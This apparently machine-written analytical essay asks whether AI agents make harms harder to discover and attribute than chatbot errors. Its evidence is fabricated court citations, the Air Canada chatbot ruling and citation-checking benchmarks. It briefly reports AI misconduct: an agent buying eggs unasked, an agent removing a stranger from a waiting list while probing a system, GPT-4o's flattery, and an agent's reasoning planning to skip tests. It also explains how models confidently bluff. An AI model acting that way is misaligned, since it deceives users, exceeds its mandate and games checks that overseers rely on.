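# Late-discovered chatbot failures as a baseline for judging AI agent incidents

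## Chatbot errors, agent errors and the question of what agents add

A chatbot is an AI system that produces text for a person, who decides what to do with it. An AI agent takes actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, to pursue a goal someone gave it. Both usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of a huge body of text and generates new text from them. Much of what turns such a model into an agent is the ordinary software around it, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls scaffolding. This software connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a bank account, and handles inputs and outputs.

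People have overlooked chatbot errors or argued afterwards about who was to blame for them. Lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot invented, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for incorrect refund advice from the chatbot on its website. A stronger worry about agents is that they cause harm that is discovered late and can't be attributed to anyone. This may be right, but chatbots also led to late discoveries and disputes over blame, so agency need not be the cause.

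The same request can result in a chatbot error or an agent error, depending on whether the system can only report or also act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a journalist who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. If it had only been allowed to report, he would have got a list.

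A system's autonomy is how much it does between one point of human involvement and the next. One user approves every command, another approves a plan and lets the agent carry it out, and a third reads a summary when the work is over. Wang and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice people make when they deploy a system, so the same model can fail differently on the same task in different set-ups. They sort incidents into only two bands, low and high autonomy. They concede that this groups approving a plan with reading a summary afterwards, although a user who sees the plan can still stop it.

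### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, none of them in autumn, when Kalai was born.

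Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model fits its probabilities to a large body of text. They compare generating statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then prove that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

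$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly on a test mix of half valid statements and half random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after pretraining. With birthdays, for example, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in the text helps with a date that the text does not contain. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

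Developers then train the model further, often to reduce hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the hallucinations that remain. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and abstaining would score better. Human feedback also encourages guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an honest "not sure".

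How far this can improve is partly open. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Developers have evidently made progress in getting models to abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. By November 2026 the lowest such rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 68% of the questions correctly.

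The form of the remaining errors affects whether anyone discovers them. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be honest. A precise date looks as if somebody has checked it. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, covered a study of seven chatbots before the midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One chatbot gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Few readers would spot the mistake, because such rules differ between states and even precincts and change with each election, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains.

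### One wrong deadline, twice

Suppose a city housing office gives grants for roof repairs, and applications close on 30 April. The online form shuts automatically at midnight on whatever closing date is in the office's database.

On 3 March a clerk setting up the form asks a chatbot for the closing date. The chatbot gives 31 March, the date from an earlier year. The clerk reads the answer, sees nothing odd and types it into the database. On 1 April the form stops accepting submissions. On 14 April a homeowner who has the printed leaflet phones, and a supervisor compares the leaflet with the database.

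In another version of this case, an agent does the clerk's job. The office has given it permission to edit the database and told it to keep the grant records current. On 3 March it retrieves last year's notice and changes the closing date to 31 March. The form shuts at the same moment as in the clerk's case, and the same homeowner phones.

| | Chatbot and clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 3 March: the chatbot gives a wrong date | 3 March: the agent enters a wrong date |
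| Human step | 3 March: the clerk reads the date and enters it | None before the form shuts |
| First harm | 1 April: the form turns applicants away | 1 April: the form turns applicants away |
| Discovery | 14 April: the supervisor checks the leaflet | 14 April: the supervisor checks the leaflet |
| Origin settled | 15 April: the clerk finds the saved conversation | 14 April: the database log names the agent's account |
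| Responsibility settled | 2 June: the office accepts the blame | 30 June: the office and its software supplier agree to share the cost |

The clerk's part on 3 March is the human step, the point at which a person reads an AI output and acts on it, so that the harm depends on that person's decision. If the clerk had glanced at the leaflet, the error would have gone no further. People also made decisions in the agent's case, when they granted the permission and wrote the instruction, but they did so without seeing the wrong date. A human step gives someone a chance to catch the error, but people often miss it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them with little scrutiny.

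Discovery delay, the time between an error and someone recognising it, is 42 days in both stories. For the first 29 days nobody had been harmed, because the form was still open. The time between an error and its first harm is a separate quantity, and a harm can come late but be noticed immediately.

Disputes about blame are also of two kinds. An origin dispute is disagreement or ignorance about what produced an error: whether anyone used AI, which system it was, and who was running it. A responsibility dispute is disagreement about who must answer for an error whose origin everybody knows. The Air Canada case was a responsibility dispute, since the airline did not deny that its chatbot had given the advice. In the housing office, the log is enough to establish the agent's part within the day, but the argument about who pays lasts another eleven weeks. That argument involves more parties: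 the developer that built the model, the deployer that sold it as part of a product, and the operator, here the office, that set the agent running.

Small changes to either story would make the error's origin harder to find. If the clerk had deleted the conversation, the office might never learn whether the chatbot gave the wrong date or the clerk misread a correct one. The log would have shown the clerk's name if the agent had worked under the clerk's login.

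The cause of a failure can be unclear even when the system responsible is known. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The flattery clearly came from the model, but Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could only suggest that several changes, each harmless alone, had combined to produce it.

### What Chan and colleagues claim

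Both Wang and colleagues and Ezell and colleagues cite an earlier warning about agents. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wrote it when few agents were in public use, in order to anticipate harms before they happened. They decline to draw a sharp line around agents and name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

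- underspecification: it can reach a goal without instructions on how;
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: it acts as if designed to achieve some quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time.

Directness of impact means that no human step comes between a system's action and its effect. It is the characteristic closest to autonomy, which they distinguish from agency as a whole. Many factory robots, for example, work for long periods without an operator but do only what their makers specified.

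"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" lists "systemic, delayed harms" among those expected from such systems. A systemic harm is one "pervasively embedded in society", and a delayed harm is one "whose cause has a non-immediate impact". The paper calls these harms "harder to analyze" than immediate ones. It adds that they may also be more insidious, because even systems that make only low-stakes decisions can cause them. No single decision seems to matter, but together the decisions can add up to something destructive and hard to fix. The paper's example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped to raise housing costs across the United States.

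They use "delayed" to describe the 29 days before the housing form shut, and their definition doesn't cover how long anyone took to notice. It therefore doesn't establish that people discover agents' harms late. Late discovery may plausibly follow, since a harm made of a thousand small decisions offers no single event to notice or trace, but this is an inference, and they do not measure discovery times. They also regard agency as distinct from mistakes and bugs, so comparing chatbot errors with agent errors tests only part of what they had in mind. For example, an agent that raises rents exactly as its owner wished has made no error, so the comparison would miss it.

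Chan and colleagues are firmer on responsibility. They write that calling a system an agent "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system", which is close to the opposite of what people often take from them. They do discuss a "responsibility gap", a term they take from the philosopher Trystan Goetze for the distance between engineers and the consequences of what they design, but Goetze also holds that the human designers must answer for the outcome however autonomous the system is. Chan and colleagues compare this position with that of an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. The moral principle does not settle the practical question of whether an investigator can work out, in a given case, which people ought to answer.

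They also concede that an older technology, automated decision-making, can already produce "similar kinds of diffuse and long-term harms". In these systems, software decides on, say, benefits or medical care without human intervention. They think agents add the ability to work without low-level instructions and to pursue a task over a long time in an open-ended setting.

### Why the claim needs a baseline

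A late-discovered agent incident is evidence about agency only to the extent that people find comparable chatbot failures sooner, or trace them and settle the blame more easily. Suppose that 40 in every 100 agent errors go unnoticed for a month. If the same share of comparable chatbot errors goes unnoticed for as long, then something common to both hides them, such as the fluency of the text or the habit of not checking. Agency might explain the difference if the figure for chatbots is only 10 in 100.

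The difficulty is finding comparable incidents. Staff notice a missing database within minutes, whoever deleted it, but may never notice a wrong footnote. Comparing deleted databases with wrong footnotes would therefore make agents appear to speed up discovery, when the difference is due to how conspicuous the harms are. The housing office example avoids this by holding everything fixed except who enters the date, but real incidents rarely differ in only one respect. Wang and colleagues use low-autonomy incidents as their baseline because a high-autonomy incident alone would show only that a failure had occurred, not how greater autonomy had changed it. They add that their high-autonomy cases fall mostly in recent years, so the contrast is partly between older and newer products.

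The first of three possible answers is that agents add nothing new. The wrong date in the database and the wrong date in the chat window come from the same kind of model, and the clerk who was supposed to catch the chatbot's error let it through. Wang and colleagues found every type of failure in their classification at both low and high autonomy, though they caution that this partly reflects how they built their categories. If this answer is right, chatbot and agent errors on similar tasks should stay hidden for about as long and cause about as much argument.

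Agents may instead make both problems worse. Without a human step, nobody has a reason to read the date before it does damage, and the agent can act on its own error, for example by closing files or sending refusals. It may also harm people who have never dealt with it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system would let it do. They also argue that responsibility becomes harder to assign, because whoever configured the deployment bears part of it.

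Agents may also make some harms easier to find and trace. An edit to a database can leave a record of the time, the account and the old value, whereas a clerk's reliance on a chatbot leaves a trace only if somebody keeps the conversation. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators could test explanations of an incident against agents' activity logs and the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests. Only people who have these records can use them, and public incident databases, which depend on voluntary reports, usually do not have them.

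The answers can also differ for discovering an error and assigning blame for it. If an agent has its own login and no human is involved in the process, its error could go unnoticed for months, but investigators could still use the log to trace it to the agent within minutes of the first complaint.

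## How fabricated court citations escape notice and who finds them

Court cases give unusually exact dates for chatbot errors because courts record the day each document arrives. A fabricated citation is a reference to a court case, quotation or publication that does not exist, usually generated by an AI system. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A typical American citation gives the names of the parties, the volume and page of the printed series containing the decision, the court and the year. A language model can produce a perfectly formatted citation to a decision that does not exist.

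Several people could catch a false citation in a court filing, but people have failed to do so at every stage. One lawyer drafts the filing and another may sign it. The opponent answers it, and the judge and the judge's staff read both sides. If the citation gets into the judge's order, the losing side can still object on appeal.

### The lawyers who draft and sign

On 1 March 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca in New York over an alleged knee injury filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel's order punishing the lawyers, *Mata v. Avianca*, describes how the citations got into the filing unnoticed.

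Steven Schwartz, who drafted the document, looked for the full text of one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and could not find it. He also knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one, but either way he did not mention the failed search. He believed that ChatGPT could not invent a case, so he assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to access.

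Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

Two lawyers' signatures failed as a check in much the same way in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming. On 22 January 2025, three lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. The motions cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One of the lawyers, Rudwin Ayala, had uploaded his draft to his firm's in-house AI tool with requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine", and he checked none of the results. The other two apparently never received a copy, although their electronic signatures were on it. Even a quick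 reading might have alerted them, because the fake citations lacked page references and the full dates that legal databases supply automatically.

Specialised legal tools do not remove the need to look cases up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

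### Why an opponent may not look

Opposing lawyers have a motive to expose fake citations. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers listed seven cited decisions they could not find. The defendants in Wyoming caught the fakes in a week, even though Ayala had asked for cases on the general requirements for the motion he was filing, which hardly anyone disputes.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, the opponent did not notice that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief were fake.

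Fabricated citations escape notice partly because checking them costs money. *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog written mostly by law professors, describes the work involved. Software can check a whole brief at once, but a lawyer then has to examine every citation it flags, rule out innocent typing errors and write up the rest, all at the client's expense. The effort makes sense for a case on which the opponent's argument depends, but many citations support minor points that both sides accept, and a lawyer gains little by checking those.

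A fake citation can also support a correct statement of the law, so an opponent who checks only whether the law is right would find nothing wrong. One example is *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case in a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations kept by Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher. Lawyers who had cited fakes asked the judge to consider that real decisions supported the same points. The judge refused and called that support "a stroke of pure luck".

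When a case has several parties, each may leave the checking to another. One lawyer's brief in the appeal *Landberg v. City of New York* contained apparent fabrications, and the judges asked the lawyers for two other parties why they had not pointed them out. One had not noticed that the legal standard was wrong. The city's lawyer had read all the briefs but focused on a different issue because this one did not concern her client.

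The lawyers responsible for fabricated citations may not recognize the problem even after an opponent points it out. LoDuca did not read Avianca's reply before forwarding it to Schwartz, who read it but still did not suspect ChatGPT. Ayala said he first learned of the problem from the judge's order of 6 February, eight days after the defendants pointed it out.

### From the brief into the judge's order

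Judges look up some of the cases cited to them, but not all. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, in Minnesota, the judge discovered only after the hearing, while looking up the key authorities to read them, that some cited cases did not exist. This method catches fakes that matter to the argument, but a fake on a minor point can escape the judge for the same reason it escaped the opponent.

Court staff can also introduce errors. On 30 June 2025 a federal court in New Jersey published an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. In a letter to the judge, US senator Grassley (2025) listed the errors that the defendants' lawyers had reported. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making and quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and it described motions as denied when other courts had granted them. Neals (2025), the judge, replied that a law school intern had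 used ChatGPT without permission. He wrote that his chambers normally put each draft through several reviews, including a check by citation software, but that this opinion was published before any of them.

A second federal judge, Wingate, explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to draft an order of 20 July 2025, and that it too went out before the usual review. Each judge's usual review might well have caught the errors.

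Fabricated citations can escape notice in a third way, because judges in many state courts often sign orders that one side's lawyer has drafted. This seems to have happened in Georgia, where a court relied on non-existent cases when it refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a lawyer had apparently prepared the order.

In a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, Joan Pablo Torres Campos sought shared custody and his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, opposed him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) traces the fabricated citations to Munoz's lawyer. Torres's lawyer did not notice that the cases were fake and cited them in a proposed order he submitted to the judge. The judge adopted the order, which ruled against Torres.

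In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026), the managing attorney of a California appeal court, argues that a fake case gains legitimacy as it passes through real legal documents. A reader who finds it in a judge's order has less reason to doubt it. Even people who know about the fakes can pass them on by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm included three of ChatGPT's fake cases in a brief's table of authorities, then noticed and corrected the mistake.

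An appeal can reverse a ruling that relies on fabricated citations, but perhaps not for a party who objects too late. ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases* reports that the appeal judges in the dog case agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on fictional cases. They upheld the order anyway, because Torres's side had drafted it and had not objected until much later. Another California panel reversed a judgment nearly three months afterwards. Atkins (2026), in *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law*, reports that the trial judge had put one side's bogus citations into her ruling even though someone had alerted her to them beforehand.

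### Discovery dates in five cases

The table separates the discovery of the errors from what the court did about them. Discovery means the first recorded time someone pointed them out.

| Case | Errors enter the record | Discovery | Discoverer | Gap | Court's later response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | 1 March 2023 | 15 March 2023 | Opponent's lawyers | 14 days | Sanctions, 22 June 2023 |
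| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming) | 22 January 2025 | 29 January 2025 | Opponents' lawyers | 7 days | Sanctions, 24 February 2025 |
| *CorMedix* (New Jersey) | 30 June 2025 | 22 July 2025 | Defendants' lawyers | 22 days | Opinion withdrawn, 23 July 2025 |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* (Georgia) | Between October 2023 and July 2024 | By 30 June 2025 | The wife, on appeal | At most 21 months | Order set aside, 30 June 2025 |
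| *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (California) | Before the trial court's order | After that order | The losing side, which had drafted it | Outlasted the trial proceedings | Order upheld, 5 March 2026 |

The Georgia dates only set limits on the gap, which may be much shorter than 21 months. The wife filed her petition in October 2023 (Court of Appeals of Georgia, *Shahid v. Esaam*, 2025). The order refusing it came between then and 18 July 2024, when the Court of Appeals gave her leave to appeal (Court of Appeals of Georgia, *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024). In her brief, she pointed out the two fictitious cases some time before the court set the order aside (Watkins, *Shahid v. Esaam*, 2025).

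The exact gaps may also overstate how long the fabrications went unnoticed. Avianca's lawyers told the court about the missing cases in their scheduled reply, but they could have noticed days earlier. The gaps depend partly on the lawsuit's timetable, which requires the other side to read and answer a document within a set time.

Measuring the delay from filing to sanction (the court's penalty for misconduct), instead of to discovery, would give very different results. Castel punished the lawyers in *Mata* 113 days after the filing, eight times the discovery delay. For most of that period, everyone except the lawyers responsible had good reason to think the cases were fake. Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, and on 25 April they submitted text that ChatGPT had supplied. They began to admit the truth only on 25 May. In Wyoming, where the lawyers confessed within days of the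 judge's order, the whole process took 33 days.

Five well-known cases can't establish a typical delay, and there may be longer gaps than these. They do suggest that fakes last longer once they get into a court order. The two quickest discoveries concerned a brief that the opponent had to answer, while in Georgia and in the dog case the fakes got into an order and remained there until the appeal. But *CorMedix* shows that an error in an order can be found quickly if the party it harms can recognise that it never said the words attributed to it.

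### A duty to check the other side's citations

Several judges have begun to blame opposing lawyers who fail to notice fabricated citations. The presiding judge in *Landberg* told one such lawyer that he was "befuddled" by the lawyer's silence, because judges rely on lawyers to point out fabrications. The lawyer apologised and promised to check every case in future, even those cited for general principles.

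Trial judges have written that they expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. In *Nuvola*, a lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases cited against his client. The judge told him that lawyers on both sides must do a basic check of each other's citations, and that the court should not be the "last line of defense". In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a Texas case, the judge warned that unchecked errors might persist and lead to an outcome the law did not support. A Mississippi judge quoted this warning in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* and told all parties to report misuse of AI.

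So far, the duty to check an opponent's citations is weak. The judges in *Nuvola* and *Elizondo* said that the opponent's oversight did not deserve a sanction, and The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that courts will start punishing lawyers for it. The blog at first took the view that lawyers need not check every citation used against them, but it now advises them to run the software on opponents' filings to avoid annoying the judge. The dog case gives lawyers a stronger incentive, because Torres's lawyer lost his client the right to challenge the decision.

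The duty also makes opponents pay to look for errors they did not make, before they know whether there are any. Courts can shift that cost to the lawyers responsible afterwards. The Wyoming lawyers paid their opponents' fees for answering the motions, and in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida case in Charlotin's database, a judge ordered a lawyer who kept filing hallucinated material after a warning to pay $85,567.

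People who represent themselves often can't perform the check because they have no access to commercial legal databases, and sometimes neither side has a lawyer. This was the case in *AQ v. BW*, a Canadian dispute in which one party cited a false version of a section of the tribunal's own governing law. The tribunal recognised it as a probable hallucination. It was very well placed to do so, and might have had more trouble with an invented decision from a distant court.

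### How many cases have come to light

Charlotin's database held 206 cases on 10 July 2025. By the end of that December it held an estimated 712, with about 90% of the decisions dating from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

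The database has grown more slowly during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The most recent figures may still rise as Charlotin learns of more decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is not that large. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases predate 2026, over 200 more than Bloomberg Government counted at the end of 2025.

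A case normally enters the database only when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, and neither is a fake citation that a lawyer withdraws before a judge comments on it. The total therefore includes only errors that someone discovered and a court chose to write about. Coverage is best for the United States, where court documents are easier to obtain. Each entry carries the date of the court's decision, so readers have to check the original filings to work out how long discovery took. *CorMedix* appears under 23 July, the day of the withdrawal.

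Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn used the database in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* to find out which lawyers were making these mistakes. Pfefferkorn downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those involving lawyers, paralegals or federal defenders. Removing one duplicate and two cases that concerned people without lawyers left 114 cases, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Pfefferkorn then read each court order to identify the responsible lawyer and firm, and checked the docket (the court's list of filings in a case) when the order did not name them. Pfefferkorn took firm sizes from websites and directories, with some guesswork about who practised alone.

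The 114 cases involved 129 firms and public bodies. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the faulty document in 56% of cases and the defendant's side in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy, where the parties do not divide clearly into plaintiff and defendant. Only 34 court orders identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

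Small firms may make more of these errors because they have less time and fewer colleagues to check a draft. They may also get caught more often, if large firms tend to correct their mistakes before a judge writes about them. The sample cannot separate the two explanations. Pfefferkorn also did not count how many errors the opponent found and how many the court found, so the sample does not show how much discovery depends on an adversary. The same download contained 160 US cases involving people who represented themselves, more than the total involving lawyers.

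### What automated checkers catch

Software could perform the check that people skip. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test of how well AI systems do it. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, too early for chatbots to have written them, and inserted errors into half. They added 300 summaries of court decisions that language models had written, and compared each one with the real decision. The test covers five kinds of error:

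- a citation that leads to no case;
- a case name attached to another case's citation;
- a wrong page number within the right case;
- a quotation with a word or two changed;
- a real case cited for something it did not decide.

The researchers ran five models both without tools and as agents that could search legal databases and the web, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent. They measured recall, the share of errors each system found, and precision, the share of its warnings that were right.

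| System | Errors found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as a searching agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Searching helped GPT-5 a great deal, but more than half of its warnings were still false alarms. Claude Code's warnings were much more reliable, though it missed over a third of the errors. A lawyer who wants to catch every error would prefer GPT-5 with search despite the extra work, while someone screening thousands of filings might prefer Claude Code.

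Errors that a database lookup can expose were the easiest to find. With search tools, all but one small model found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. For many cases, only commercial databases hold the official page numbers.

Gaps in the free databases also cause false alarms. The original briefs contained 27,949 different citations, about a tenth of which were missing from CourtListener, a large free collection of US decisions. The test included 132 valid citations that were not in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better because it more often searched other sources before deciding. Schwartz made the opposite mistake when he assumed that a case he could not find was merely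 hard to find.

Length is another obstacle. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the test excerpts, although the median excerpt contained only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

The same technology could search court records for fakes that nobody has reported. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reports something close to this, though it was not the study's aim. Their agent flagged more than ten citation errors that people had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 of a series for a case in volume 276. The briefs date from 2021 or earlier and the agent used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, so the errors had been in public records for at least three and a half years. They were slips in citing real cases and probably did little harm, but they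 show that a mistake can stay in a court file for years when nobody has a reason to look for it.

Fakes are rare, which would complicate a deliberate search of this kind. Suppose that one citation in 1,000 is fake, and that a checker flags every fake but also 5% of the real citations. Among 10,000 citations, it would flag 10 fakes and about 500 real cases, and a person would have to sort them out. The share of warnings that are correct would probably be much lower in ordinary court files than in the test, where half the brief excerpts contained an inserted error.

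### Why lawsuits expose these errors

Three features of a lawsuit help people find fabricated citations. The first is that filings are public, or at least open to the other side and the judge, so someone else can catch a fake case that the author didn't check. A private memo citing the same case might never have a second reader.

An adversary also has something to gain from exposing a fabricated citation. Avianca's lawyers wanted the case dismissed, and showing that the passenger's authorities did not exist directly helped them. The defendants in *CorMedix* had a similar interest in correcting an opinion that attributed statements to them that they had not made. An opponent has little to gain when the fake concerns a point they don't care about, as in *Landberg*.

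Anyone can look up whether a case exists, usually without understanding the argument it supports. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that finds the case matching a citation, made by the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener. A version for software developers checks every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million. Canada has a more complete free database, CanLII, and Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that expected even people without lawyers to perform "a simple search" there.

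These conditions make court filings a demanding baseline for AI agents. Opposing lawyers have a professional reason to look for errors in a filing, but nobody may have such a reason to examine an agent's action. This difference could partly explain why an agent's error goes unnoticed for a month, compared with 14 days in *Mata*.

The third advantage applies only to some legal errors. Hicks points out that a lookup cannot show whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. Somebody has to read the decision, and perhaps also check whether a later court has overturned it. Hicks describes recent tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases in such briefs are real, and the prose reads like ordinary legal writing. An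 opponent has little reason to report an unnecessary concession and may just accept it.

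## Who answers for a chatbot's error

The people affected by a chatbot's error may disagree about who should pay for it long after someone finds it. Air Canada admitted within three months that the chatbot on its website had misled a customer, but the customer got no money until a tribunal ordered the airline to pay a year later.

### The refund advice on Air Canada's website

Rivers (2024), the member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, reconstructed the events from emails and screenshots. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a bereavement fare, a reduced price for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family, and asked the chatbot about it. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within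 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Its answer linked to a page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip.

Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day. Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. That call could have exposed the error within hours, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for the reduced fare. Moffatt booked the flight home on 16 November and asked for the refund the next day.

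Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not accept claims after travel, though Rivers gives no date for this. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The discovery delay was therefore at most 89 days. The screenshot also prevented a dispute about where the error came from.

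The two sides still disagreed about who was responsible. The representative pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page, and further emails did not settle the dispute. Rivers ruled on 14 February 2024, about fifteen months after the advice and just over a year after the airline's admission.

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements in Canadian law:

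1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own page on bereavement travel contradicted it.
3. The airline made the statement negligently. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
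5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

The third finding has the least support, and a better-prepared airline might have won. Barry Sookman, a lawyer who wrote a textbook on Canadian internet law, regrets that the decision explains so little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada could have described how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that it had taken reasonable care even though this answer was wrong, but it gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. It also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but did not produce them, so Rivers disregarded them.

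Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. By the decision's own figures, the damages are C$20 too low. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36. Moffatt's claim was based on the right total, but Rivers mistakenly revised the claim. An error in adding up the reduced price of the first flight lowered the damages by another C$10.

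### Whose phrase was "separate legal entity"?

According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, that argument covers human staff as well as software. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers noted that the airline gave no reason for it and wrote that, "in effect", the airline was suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. People often attribute that description to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's.

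Retellings tend to omit those two words. In Sookman's summary, the airline "asserted" that the chatbot should be considered a separate entity. Sookman prepared the post with help from Microsoft's Copilot and jokes in a footnote that any mistakes in the post are Copilot's. A reader can't tell which of them dropped the qualification, but the post appears under Sookman's name.

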